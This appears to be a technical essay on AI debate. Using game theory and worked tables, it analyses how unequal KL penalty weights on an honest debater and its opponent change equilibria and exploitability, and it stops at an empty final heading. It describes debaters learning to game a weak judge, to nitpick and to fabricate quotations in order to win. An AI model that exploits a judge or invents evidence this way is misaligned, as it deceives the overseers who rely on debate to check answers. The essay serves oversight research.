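# Unequal KL penalties in AI debate and the exploitation of an anchored honest debater

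## Debate as a zero-sum game with a penalty on each player

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that their overseers cannot check unaided. Two models argue before a weaker judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning model. When developers train language models on a reward, they often subtract a penalty for drifting away from a fixed earlier model. In a debate, each model can have its own penalty, and the two penalties can differ. If the honest debater is penalized more heavily for drifting than its opponent, it may lose even when it argues for the true answer. No published experiment appears to have varied the two penalties separately in a language-model debate, so the evidence comes from theory, other games, and debates whose players were limited in other ways.

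### One debate, from question to verdict

For example, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model plays both debaters, a proposer and a critic, under different prompts. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution with a final answer. The critic reads the problem and the visible solution and writes a short critique. The judge, a smaller model that does not change during training, reads the problem, the visible solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Training then makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely.

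The original version of debate is more symmetrical, since either debater may propose or criticize. Both state an answer, then they take turns making statements up to a limit, and a human decides who said the most true and useful things. Debater A is the one that developers want to be honest, and debater B is its opponent.

The two debaters' rewards always add up to one. Subtracting a half from each makes them add up to zero without changing either debater's best move, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. One debater can gain only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

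Irving and colleagues argue that debate should favour honesty because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Their clearest example is counting primes. Suppose a debater gives a false count of the primes below some enormous number. When asked for the count in each half of the range, the debater must lie about at least one half, and the opponent points to that half. They keep halving the range until the lie concerns a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. With some addition and one primality test, the judge can catch an error in a count too long for anyone to carry out, and an honest count would pass the same checks.

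Irving and colleagues hope that, if the claim holds for ordinary questions too, two skilled debaters will both settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can, and that training will reach this outcome and stay there. The second hope has had less attention, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) says that the literature has mostly ignored how to ensure that a model learns the right answers. In practice, a critic can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead. The prime-counting argument also assumes an opponent who points to the correct half every time, which a penalty that discourages some replies can prevent.

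### The game in miniature

A small invented game illustrates the terms. Debater A has a correct answer and can defend it with either a full derivation or a short summary. Debater B can either dispute a step or claim that something is missing. Each entry is A's probability of winning.

| | B disputes a step | B alleges a gap |
|---|---|---|
| A gives a full derivation | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A gives a short summary | 0.7 | 0.5 |

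If A always gives the derivation, B disputes a step and A wins 30% of the time. If A always gives the summary, B alleges a gap and A wins half the time. A can do better with a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over its options. (A language model's policy is already a mixed strategy over possible texts.) If A gives the derivation with probability x, it wins with probability 0.7 − 0.4x when B disputes a step and 0.5 + 0.4x when B alleges a gap. A's worst-case chance of winning is highest when these are equal, at x = 1/4, where A wins 60% of the time whatever B does.

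That mixture is A's maximin strategy, which makes its worst-case win rate as high as possible. B's counterpart is an even split, which holds A to 60% whatever A does. When both play this way, neither gains by changing strategy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The 60% is called the value of the game. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two players' guarantees always coincide in finite two-player zero-sum games. *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Etessami, 2026) gives a short proof that the Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs in which each player's strategy has the best possible worst case.

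Shah's lecture slides for a University of Toronto course also describe maximin as the strategy a player would choose if it had to commit first and the opponent replied after seeing the choice. A deployed model is in roughly that position, since its weights are fixed and an adversary can study them. Playing maximin can mean winning less often against a predictable opponent. Against a B that only ever alleges gaps, A should give the derivation every time and win 90%, but A would win only 30% by doing the same after B switched strategies.

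### The price of leaving the reference

The usual penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy x and a reference policy p, the fixed model that the penalty holds the debater close to,

KL(x ‖ p) = Σ x(i) · ln( x(i) / p(i) )

where the sum runs over the options i and the natural logarithm gives the answer in units called nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if x ever uses an option to which p gives no probability. Suppose A's reference likes to show its work and gives the derivation 80% of the time. The distance from there to the maximin mixture of 25% and 75% is

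0.25 · ln(0.25/0.8) + 0.75 · ln(0.75/0.2) ≈ −0.29 + 0.99 = 0.70 nats.

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.67, so the order matters; training penalties put the trained policy first. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so trainers sample some and add up the differences in log-probability token by token. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that several common ways of doing this push the model in a different direction from the one the formula prescribes, and that some made training unstable. The penalty weight in a configuration file is therefore only a rough guide to how closely a model is kept to its reference policy.

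Now let r(i) be A's win rate with argument i, averaged over whatever B does in reply, and let the penalty weight α be the cost per nat. A's problem is to choose x to maximize

Σ x(i) · r(i) − α · KL(x ‖ p).

The probabilities must add up to one, so attach a multiplier λ to that condition and set the derivative with respect to each x(i) to zero:

r(i) − α · ( ln( x(i)/p(i) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Rearranged, this says that ln x(i) equals ln p(i) plus r(i)/α plus a constant that is the same for every option. Exponentiate, and let a number Z absorb the constant:

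x*(i) = p(i) · exp( r(i)/α ) / Z.

The best penalized policy, x*, is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(payoff/α), where α is the penalty weight, and the results rescaled to add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the same formula without calculus. The identity used there also shows that any other policy x has a penalized payoff exactly α · KL(x ‖ x*) below that of x*, so the solution is unique.

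As an example of the formula, suppose B always disputes steps, so the derivation is worth 0.3 to A and the summary 0.7. The reference still gives the derivation 80% of the time.

| Penalty weight α | Probability of the summary | A's win rate | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.38 | under 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.015 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
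| no penalty | 1 | 0.70 | 1.61 |

Under this formula, an option that the reference policy never uses keeps probability zero for any positive α, however often it would win. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds of one option against another by at most exp(1/α). This factor is about 2.7 at α = 1, which leaves the player little freedom to depart from the reference, and about 22,000 at α = 0.1.

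### Why developers add it

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the model's output varied, and it keeps the model in the region where the learned reward is still a valid guide. In their style continuation tasks, where human raters judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress the first reason, arguing that without a penalty the optimal policy puts all its probability on whichever text scores highest, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want.

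The penalty has a weaker record as a defence against gaming the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model against a judge that scored without reasoning first. They tried no penalty and weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the model gamed the judge in much the same way every time. But even a weight of 0.1 is a fairly loose penalty. Their method rescales scores to a standard deviation of one, so by the formula above, training could still raise the relative odds of an output that scores one standard deviation above another by a factor of about 22,000. The result doesn't show what a really tight penalty would do.

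Many developers have stopped using a KL penalty to a reference. Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* lists several 2026 training recipes without one, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In one recipe that Lambert helped develop, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version left it out. An opponent with a penalty weight of zero is therefore a normal result of current training methods.

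There is a further reason to penalize debater A. If its reference is a model fine-tuned to argue honestly, which quotes accurately, concedes points it cannot defend and almost never invents a flaw, developers hope the penalty will preserve those habits through training that rewards only winning. Instructions may not be enough to preserve them. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to look for the strongest case against them, but after training both groups nitpicked alike.

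The protection the penalty gives depends on its coefficient α. Suppose the honest reference fabricates a quotation once in a million arguments, and fabricating would raise the debater's win rate by 0.3 over anything else it could say. At α = 0.1, the odds of fabrication rise by a factor of e³, about 20, to one in 50,000. At α = 0.02, they rise by a factor of e¹⁵, about 3.3 million, and the debater fabricates about three times out of four. A tight enough penalty therefore preserves honesty in this example. But KL divergence depends only on probabilities, so the penalty would have the same effect on a truthful rebuttal that was equally rare under the reference and would win just as often.

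### Two penalties in one game

Let x and y be the policies of A and B, and let u(x, y) be A's win rate. Each player has a penalty, and B's has its own reference q and weight β.

A maximizes u(x, y) − α · KL(x ‖ p)

B maximizes 1 − u(x, y) − β · KL(y ‖ q)

Each debater's best policy is still its own reference multiplied by exp(payoff/weight), but the payoffs now depend on what the other debater does. In a regularized equilibrium, each debater's policy is the best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing its policy once its penalty is subtracted. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) defines this equilibrium for general zero-sum games. It usually differs from the Nash equilibrium of the unpenalized game and depends on the references, as *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) notes. That paper and *Fast Rates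 in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) both allow each player its own reference but give all players the same weight.

The constraints on two debaters can be unequal in three ways.

The penalty weights, α for debater A and β for debater B, can differ. A developer might choose a large α to protect A's honesty and a small β so that B searches hard for objections. A debater with a large weight is anchored, meaning it stays near its reference policy even where moving away would win more debates.

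The players' references can differ even when their penalty weights are equal. A might start from a model fine-tuned for honesty and B from one fine-tuned to attack. When one network plays both roles, the references still differ somewhat by default, because the model gives different distributions over texts under a proposer's prompt and a critic's prompt.

The constraint can also apply in training but not in use, because the penalty is only a term in the training objective. Someone may train B further without it, sample a hundred critiques from B and submit the best, or replace B with a different model. A still has the policy it learned against the constrained B.

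### Handicaps that resemble a penalty

Other inequalities between debaters can produce similar win rates for different reasons. A difference in ability is the easiest to confuse with a difference in penalty. A weak debater cannot find the winning argument, whereas an anchored debater can find it but is penalized too heavily for using it. Retraining with a smaller KL weight β separates the two cases because it helps only the anchored debater. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied debates without debate training and found that they helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Changing β would not make up for a critic's lack of that skill.

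Unequal compute is harder to distinguish from an unequal penalty. Kenton and colleagues gave each role about half of every training batch. A debater with a much smaller share would probably end up closer to its starting point, and could look just like an anchored debater even without a penalty. Giving one side more private reasoning or more attempts per argument would also favour it without changing either penalty.

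Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, using both an instruction and a deduction proportional to the excess, and left the proposer's solution uncapped. This constraint is unequal, but it depends only on length. A KL penalty applies to any shift away from what the reference model would have written, at any length, whereas a critic under a 100-word cap can fill all 100 words with invented errors without incurring a deduction.

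## How the equilibrium moves when the two penalty weights differ

Let M be the table of A's win rates, with a row for each of A's options and a column for each of B's. When A plays policy x and B plays policy y, A's win rate is xᵀMy, the average of the table's entries weighted by how often each pair of options occurs. The two penalized objectives then combine into one:

max over x, min over y of F(x, y) = xᵀMy − α · KL(x ‖ p) + β · KL(y ‖ q)

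B is the minimizing player, so a cost to B has to increase F, which is why B's penalty has a plus sign. It may look odd that A's objective now contains B's penalty, since A gains nothing when B drifts. But A chooses x while y stays fixed, so B's penalty is a constant in A's problem and doesn't affect which x is best. The same is true of A's penalty in B's problem. The separately penalized debate therefore has exactly the same equilibria as the zero-sum game with payoff F. (This depends on the debaters choosing at the same time. It fails when B reads A's argument first.)

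### Why there is only one equilibrium

Write (My)ᵢ for the win rate of A's option i against y, and (xᵀM)ⱼ for A's win rate when B uses option j. For the two debaters, the formula for the best penalized policy becomes

x(i) = p(i) · exp( (My)ᵢ / α ) / Z_A

y(j) = q(j) · exp( −(xᵀM)ⱼ / β ) / Z_B

where Z_A and Z_B are again the rescaling constants. Both equations have to hold at once. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* notes that solving them exactly is impractical in large games, and approximates the solution by repeated self-play updates instead.

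F is concave in x and convex in y, and the minimax theorem covers such functions, so an equilibrium exists. Suppose there were two, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). Because each policy is a best response to its partner,

F(x₁, y₁) ≥ F(x₂, y₁) ≥ F(x₂, y₂) ≥ F(x₁, y₂) ≥ F(x₁, y₁).

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal, and x₁ and x₂ are both best responses to y₁. When α > 0, A has only one best response to any y, so x₁ = x₂. Likewise, y₁ = y₂ when β > 0. The argument does not require α and β to be equal.

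### Very large and very small weights

As α grows, the factor exp((My)ᵢ/α) approaches one for every option, so A's policy approaches its reference p. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound on the remaining distance for a learning algorithm that gives each player its own weight and reference. In the long run, the KL divergence is at most the largest possible reward divided by the weight, which in debate is 1/α. This is because A could always go back to p, which would remove the whole penalty and lose at most one win per debate, so the penalty can't be worth more than one win. Once A is stuck at p, B has an ordinary one-player problem and tilts its own reference towards whatever beats p.

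If α goes to zero while β stays fixed, A uses only the arguments that win most often against B's current policy. This is usually not a Nash equilibrium, because A is responding to an opponent that still has a penalty. B's equilibrium policy is still unique, but A's may not be. F is now linear in x, so A may have several equilibrium mixtures if two arguments win equally often.

The pair approaches a Nash equilibrium of the original game only when both weights go to zero. Guan, Zhang and Tsiotras (2020), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation*, therefore designed an algorithm that changes the regularization as it learns. For fixed weights in two-player zero-sum games, Jacob and colleagues show that neither player can gain more by switching strategies than the larger of two amounts, each proportional to one player's weight. So loosening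 B's penalty alone does not tighten this bound if A's amount is larger.

For text, the bound is probably useless. A simple version of A's term is α · ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the reference probability of A's least likely option. A paragraph can easily have a probability below e⁻¹⁰⁰, which makes the term at least 100α. If α is above 0.01, the bound is then greater than one and doesn't constrain a win rate. Finding how far a given pair of weights moves the outcome requires analyzing the game itself.

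### A worked example

Suppose A can give a plain reply or a rebuttal that exposes a trick, and B can offer a fair critique or a trick. These are A's win rates:

| | B is fair | B uses a trick |
|---|---|---|
| A replies plainly | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A gives the rebuttal | 0.6 | 0.7 |

A's reference replies plainly 95% of the time, and B's reference is fair 99% of the time. If both played their references, A would win 78.4% of debates. In the Nash equilibrium without penalties, A replies plainly 1/7 of the time, B is fair 5/7 of the time, and A wins 62.9% of debates.

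Let a be A's plain share and f be B's fair share. With two options each, the best-response formulas reduce to a pair of equations in log-odds:

ln( a/(1−a) ) = ln 19 + (0.7f − 0.5)/α

ln( f/(1−f) ) = ln 99 + (0.1 − 0.7a)/β

The constants ln 19 and ln 99 come from the references, and the other terms are the differences in payoff between the two options. Solving the two equations numerically gives the following.

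| α | β | A's plain share | B's fair share | A's win rate | Penalized value F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.958 | 0.982 | 0.782 | 0.783 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.788 | 0.787 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.281 | 0.389 | 0.658 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.803 | 0.494 | 0.527 | 0.677 |

When both penalty weights are 1, the equilibrium barely moves. Loosening only A's penalty also changes little, because B is nearly always fair and the plain reply is already A's best response to a fair B.

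Loosening only B's penalty halves A's win rate. B now uses tricks 72% of the time, and against that mixture A wins 67% of debates with the rebuttal and 37% with the plain reply. But at α = 1, this 30-point advantage multiplies A's odds of choosing the rebuttal by only e^0.30, about 1.35, raising them from 1 to 19 to about 1 to 14.

When both weights are 0.1, A recovers some of the loss but still wins ten points less than at the Nash equilibrium. Equal weights handicap A more than B because A has to move 2.16 nats from its reference to reach its Nash strategy, while B has to move only 0.72.

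### The penalized value and the win rate

Write V(α, β) for the value of F at the equilibrium, x* and y* for the equilibrium policies. V changes with the weights in a simple way:

∂V/∂α = −KL(x* ‖ p)

∂V/∂β = +KL(y* ‖ q)

A small increase in α directly affects F by raising A's penalty for each nat it has already moved. Both policies also shift slightly, but because x* is at a maximum and y* at a minimum, these shifts leave F unchanged to first order. V therefore never rises with α and never falls with β. The rate of change equals the penalized player's divergence from its reference, so it is low near the reference and grows with distance. With α at 1, B's divergence is 0.002 nats at β = 1 and 2.72 nats at β = 0.1.

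Judges don't award V, though. In the third row of the table V is 0.658 and A's win rate is only 0.389. Most of the gap is the penalty of 0.272 that B pays for its tricks, which F counts in A's favour and which wins A no debates. A's actual win rate is V + α · KL(x* ‖ p) − β · KL(y* ‖ q). Differentiating this with respect to α, and using the formula for ∂V/∂α to cancel two terms, gives

d(win rate)/dα = α · dKL(x* ‖ p)/dα − β · dKL(y* ‖ q)/dα.

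A's own divergence shrinks as α rises, so the first term is negative or zero. A tighter penalty keeps A from better arguments, so A wins less often. The last term can have either sign. It is positive if tightening A's penalty also leads B to stay closer to its reference, and it can then outweigh the first term.

This happens at only some weights in the worked example. The table below gives A's equilibrium win rate in the same game for a wider range of weights.

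| | β = 1 | β = 0.17 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.782 | 0.666 | 0.389 | 0.241 | 0.240 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.788 | 0.661 | 0.527 | 0.519 | 0.629 |
| α = 0 | 0.789 | 0.646 | 0.629 | 0.629 | 0.629 |

At β = 0.17, A wins less often as its penalty gets looser. When α is 1, B plays fair 78% of the time, and against that mix A's plain reply wins 67% of the time and its rebuttal 62%. With a looser penalty, A therefore drops the rebuttal. The occasional rebuttal had helped make tricks unattractive to B, so B uses more of them once it disappears, and A's win rate falls by two points. V still rises slightly, as the formula requires, because B's penalty increases from 0.084 to 0.105.

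The effect is larger for B. At α = 0.1, A wins 51.9% against an opponent with β = 0.05 and 62.9% against one with no penalty. An unpenalized B would use the trick every time as long as A replied plainly more than 1/7 of the time, which gives A a strong enough reason to use the rebuttal that it moves all the way to its Nash strategy. With β = 0.05, B uses the trick only 69% of the time, which isn't enough to shift A that far, so B wins more often. At α = 1, having no penalty doesn't hurt B in this way, because A's penalty is too high for it to respond, and A wins only 24%.

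In equilibrium, the opponent with the lowest KL penalty weight isn't always the most damaging one. This depends on A continuing to train against B, because A can't adapt if B's penalty is removed only after A's policy is frozen.

### Uniform references: heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium

Economists have studied a version of the two-weight game as a model of human error. In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose each option with probability proportional to exp(λ · payoff), where the payoffs account for the other players' errors. A player chooses at random when λ = 0 and nearly always picks the best option when λ is very large. This choice rule is the best-response formula with a uniform reference, because p(i) is then the same for every option and cancels out, leaving λ = 1/α.

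Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, let λ vary between players. Each player draws a private λ from a distribution that everyone knows. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists in every finite game. If each distribution is a single number, everyone knows each player's λ, and a two-player zero-sum game of this kind is the two-weight debate with uniform references. If all the λs are also equal, the equilibrium is the ordinary quantal response equilibrium.

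There is some evidence that people differ in this way. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999) ran experiments on two-player games with two options each, and a model with different λ's fitted the choices significantly better than a model with a single λ. The data gave little support to another prediction of the standard model, that multiplying all the payoffs by a constant should systematically change behaviour. That prediction is more secure for a trained debater, because the penalty is part of its objective rather than a guess about its psychology.

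A language model's reference is nothing like uniform, but the results carry over. Expanding the KL terms shows that a game with references p and q has the same equilibrium as one with uniform references and the altered payoff table

M(i, j) + α · ln p(i) − β · ln q(j).

A's reference acts like a bonus of α · ln p(i) for using option i. In the worked example, this favours the plain reply over the rebuttal by 2.94α. At α = 1, that equals nearly three wins per debate, more than any argument could gain. At α = 0.1, it equals 0.29 of a win.

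*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) studies whether learners reach the equilibrium. Each player in its model has its own exploration rate, which plays the role of α or β, and continuously shifts towards the options that have earned it higher rewards. The paper proves that in zero-sum games, and in networks of them, play converges exponentially fast to the unique equilibrium from any starting point that gives every option a positive probability. Each player contributes to the speed of convergence in proportion to its own rate. The proof requires every rate to be positive, and in some of the networks play cycles forever if some players don't explore. This is mildly worrying for a debate in which only A has a penalty, although real training takes noisy, finite steps and would depart from the theory anyway.

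Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, observe that changing one player's λ has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying that player's payoffs, so dividing α by ten is equivalent to multiplying A's reward by ten. If developers multiply both debaters' rewards by ten, they loosen both penalties by the same factor, which cannot make equal weights unequal. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2019), in *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, illustrate this with a strong and a weak player at rock-paper-scissors, where the prize depends on the winning move. The two play differently in equilibrium because their λ's differ. If their λ's were equal, rescaling the table, or changing the prizes while keeping the game symmetric, could only produce equilibria in which both play alike.

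In debate, the two rewards add up to one, so they have the same standard deviation. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation over the same set of debates therefore scales both penalties by the same factor and leaves α/β unchanged.

There seems to be no general rule for how a player's payoff depends on the two weights. Ichikawa (2026), in *Thermal Min-Max Games*, also notes that research on bounded rationality has no unified account of how equilibrium values change, particularly when players differ in rationality. Some special cases are clear, however. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) finds that a strong player facing weaker ones who play a quantal response equilibrium can earn more by responding to their actual play than by using the Nash strategy. In the worked example, A's Nash strategy wins 62.9% against every B, while an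 unpenalized A wins 78.9% against a B with β = 1.

Wolpert and colleagues found that, in a coordination game with the payoffs reversed, a player can gain from being less rational because of how the other player reacts. The number of equilibria in that game can change from one to three, and a tiny change in λ can make behaviour jump. A debate with positive weights has only one equilibrium, so its behaviour cannot jump in this way, but a player can still gain from its own restraint, as the β = 0.17 column shows.

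Jacob and colleagues have experimental evidence that a small penalty can help, though for a different reason. They built agents for a version of the seven-player board game Diplomacy without negotiation, using a model trained to imitate human players as the reference. Against six copies of that imitation model, an agent with a weight of 0.001 scored about 5% better than search with no penalty. An agent with a weight of 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much. This is probably because the search also modeled the other players as human-like, which was accurate. The game isn't zero-sum and the opponents never adapted, so the result is weak evidence about an adversary that trains against the agent.

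### Separate constraints in a gridworld and in Pong

The closest thing to an experiment on the two-weight game comes from research on video games. In *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning*, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar (2018) wanted computer opponents that people could sometimes beat. They gave each player its own KL constraint relative to a uniform reference policy and tuned the two separately. Their parameters are inverse weights, so a player with a parameter of 20 has a penalty weight of 1/20. The opponent's parameter is negative when it acts as an adversary and positive when it acts as a helper.

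Their games last many moves, so a single payoff table isn't enough. They define the value of a position by the best penalized play from there on, which depends on the values of later positions. For one move, they use the concave–convex argument to show that the order of maximizing and minimizing doesn't matter. They then prove that each recalculation multiplies the gap between any two candidate sets of values by at most the discount factor on future rewards. Repeating the calculation therefore leads to a single set of values, whatever the two constraints are.

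The gridworld had five rows and six columns. The player lost 0.02 for each move and gained 1 for picking up an object, and either player could block the other. A perfectly rational adversary could always keep the player from the object. Grau-Moya and colleagues fixed the player's constraint parameter at 20 and varied the opponent's from −20 to 20. The player earned little against strong adversaries, and much more once the constraint caused the adversary to make enough mistakes to let it through. With the player's parameter at 5, the pattern was the same but the player's rewards were slightly lower.

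The same test in Pong used a neural network to estimate the value of each of the 81 combinations of moves. A player at 20 lost on average to an adversary at −50 and did well against weak or helpful opponents. These results agree with the theory's main prediction, that a player does worse when its opponent's constraint is looser. They provide little evidence about finer effects like the reversals in the worked example, since most of the comparisons cover large changes in strength. The reference was also uniform, so the constraint pushed players toward random moves, whereas a KL penalty in debate would keep debaters honest, polite or whatever else the reference was.

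### When B sees A's argument first

There is a problem with applying the policies of Grau-Moya and colleagues to simultaneous play. In the notation of debate, their formula values A's option i at

−β · ln Σ q(j) · exp( −M(i, j)/β )

with the sum running over B's options j. This is the penalized value of option i when B sees it and then picks a reply. In a simultaneous game B has to choose one mixture for all of A's options, and the right value is just the average win rate against that mixture. Ichikawa's model is explicit about the order of moves: a leader goes first and the follower's choice depends on what the leader did.

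Many debates do have this order, including those of Kenton and colleagues, but the formula is flawed there too. When B reacts to each argument separately, A's choice affects the size of B's penalty, and the formula counts that penalty in A's favor as if it were a win.

In the worked example, both weights are 0.1 and B sees A's reply. If A replies plainly, B tricks 80% of the time and A wins 32% of debates. If A rebuts, B is almost always fair and A wins 60%. But the formula gives the plain reply a value of 0.639 and the rebuttal 0.601, because B incurs a penalty of 0.32 when it responds to the plain reply. Under this formula, A would reply plainly 97% of the time and win 33% of debates. A debater rewarded only for its own wins, less its own penalty, would reply plainly 53% of the time and win 45%.

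When a proposer A and a critic B take turns, A's payoff should be its win rate against B's actual replies. The game with two separate penalties is then no longer equivalent to a zero-sum one, and the uniqueness proof doesn't apply. If A speaks once and B replies once, there is still only one solution, because B has one best reply to each argument and A has one best policy given those replies. Longer debates have to be solved the same way, backwards from the last turn.

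### Inferring an opponent's constraint from its play

A player may not know how tightly its opponent is constrained. Grau-Moya and colleagues have the player estimate the opponent's parameter by choosing the value that makes the opponent's observed moves most likely, and update the estimate after each interaction. In the gridworld, they tried opponents with true values of 5 and −10, and the estimate reached the true value from three different starting guesses. In Pong, they used the estimate to set the player's own parameter. With its parameter fixed at 50, the player was much stronger than an opponent at −20. Matching its parameter to the estimate brought its average reward to about zero.

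The guarantee is strongest when the opponent doesn't change. In that case, the fit's average excess error over the best single value in hindsight shrinks towards zero. For a changing opponent, the bound grows with the amount of change, and a debater in training changes constantly. The method also assumes that the opponent follows the best-response formula from a uniform reference. If it doesn't, the estimate settles on the closest-fitting value.

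For language-model debaters, the method would need a good estimate of how often each argument wins, which nobody has. A developer with access to both B and its reference can measure B's KL divergence from sampled arguments. Inferring β from that divergence is harder, because a small value could mean either that the penalty is strong or that A left B with nothing to gain by moving away from its reference.

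## When a heavily anchored honest debater can be exploited

A's equilibrium win rate is what it earns against the B it trained with. A different B may turn up later, so a developer also needs to know how often A wins against the worst opponent it could meet. Suppose B knows A's policy x and pays no penalty. B's best reply is whichever option gives A the lowest win rate. (Mixing options can't improve on this, because an average is never below its smallest term.) A's guaranteed win rate is therefore

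g(x) = min over j of (xᵀM)ⱼ

where (xᵀM)ⱼ is A's win rate when B uses option j. A's exploitability is how far this guarantee falls short of v, the value of the unpenalized game:

e(x) = v − g(x).

In the worked game with plain replies, rebuttals and tricks, A's reference replies plainly 95% of the time and wins 78.4% of debates against B's reference. Against a B that always uses the trick, A's reference wins only 0.95 · 0.2 + 0.05 · 0.7 = 22.5%. The game's value is 62.9%, so the exploitability of A's reference is about 40 percentage points, which its record in ordinary debates would not show.

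Nobody can compute g(x) for a language model, so the usual substitute is to freeze the model and train an opponent against it. The frozen model's win rate against that opponent is an upper limit on its guarantee, since a better opponent might push it lower. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-game agents that were nearly even head to head scored 28 points apart on this kind of test, though with only one training run for each. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an opponent trained against frozen fighting-game agents eventually beat each of them more than half the time. Agents that had learned by playing other agents held out better than one from single-player training. People could also beat some of the agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

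The argument against anchoring A is that a large α keeps A near its reference even when its usual replies lose. B finds a reply that beats them, and the judge awards B the win. A then loses debates that a less heavily anchored honest debater would have won. This argument depends on every step, and any of them can fail.

### How far α lets A move

Suppose that B has no penalty during training either. B's penalty then drops out of F, and A's equilibrium policy x* is the one that maximizes

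g(x) − α · KL(x ‖ p),

its guaranteed win rate minus its own penalty. In the worked game, B always uses the trick while A replies plainly more than 1/7 of the time. Against the trick, the rebuttal wins 0.5 more often than the plain reply, so A's log-odds of replying plainly are ln 19 − 0.5/α. A moves along this curve as α falls, and stops at the maximin mixture.

| α | A's plain share | Guaranteed win rate | Exploitability | Simple bound |
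|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.920 | 0.240 | 0.389 | 2.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.263 | 0.366 | 1.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.609 | 0.395 | 0.233 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.629 | 0 | 0 |

A reaches the maximin mixture at α ≈ 0.106. Its log-odds must fall by ln 19 + ln 6 = 4.74, and the trick lowers them by 0.5/α. If the reference used the rebuttal fifty times less often, in 0.1% of debates, the threshold would drop only to 0.057.

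The last column of the table comes from a short argument that works for any game. Let m be a maximin strategy. Since x* is the best policy for the penalized objective, m can't do better:

g(x*) − α · KL(x* ‖ p) ≥ g(m) − α · KL(m ‖ p).

But g(m) = v. Rearranging gives

e(x*) ≤ α · [ KL(m ‖ p) − KL(x* ‖ p) ].

The bracket compares how far A would have to go to reach a maximin strategy with how far it actually goes. At α = 1 the bound is above one and says nothing about a win rate. A sharper version uses the identity from Dymetman's paper. Because x* is A's best response to B's equilibrium policy, m's penalized payoff against that policy is lower by exactly α · KL(m ‖ x*). Also, m wins at least v against any B, while x* wins exactly g(x*) against an unpenalized one. So

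e(x*) ≤ α · [ KL(m ‖ p) − KL(x* ‖ p) − KL(m ‖ x*) ].

In the worked game this holds with equality at every α, because m wins 62.9% whatever B does.

KL(m ‖ p) can be small for text, even though any particular paragraph has a tiny probability, because the bound holds for every maximin strategy, including those that use the reference's own wording. Suppose A achieves its best guarantee by always making a certain rebuttal, however it is worded. A can then write what the reference would write when making that rebuttal. If the reference makes it once in a thousand debates, this policy's KL from the reference is only ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats, so α = 0.01 limits A's exploitability to 7 points, while α = 1 gives no useful limit.

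Comparing x* with p instead of m gives a floor:

g(x*) ≥ g(p) + α · KL(x* ‖ p).

So training against an unpenalized B can't leave A more exploitable than its reference, whatever α is. (Training against a restrained B can, which makes the choice of training opponent a separate problem.)

In a debate with several turns, even a frozen or anchored A can respond to a trick, because its policy includes what it would write after seeing one. If the reference policy already produces a reply that exposes the trick, A needs no retraining. The penalty matters when the reference policy's usual reply loses.

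### An honest policy may or may not be maximin

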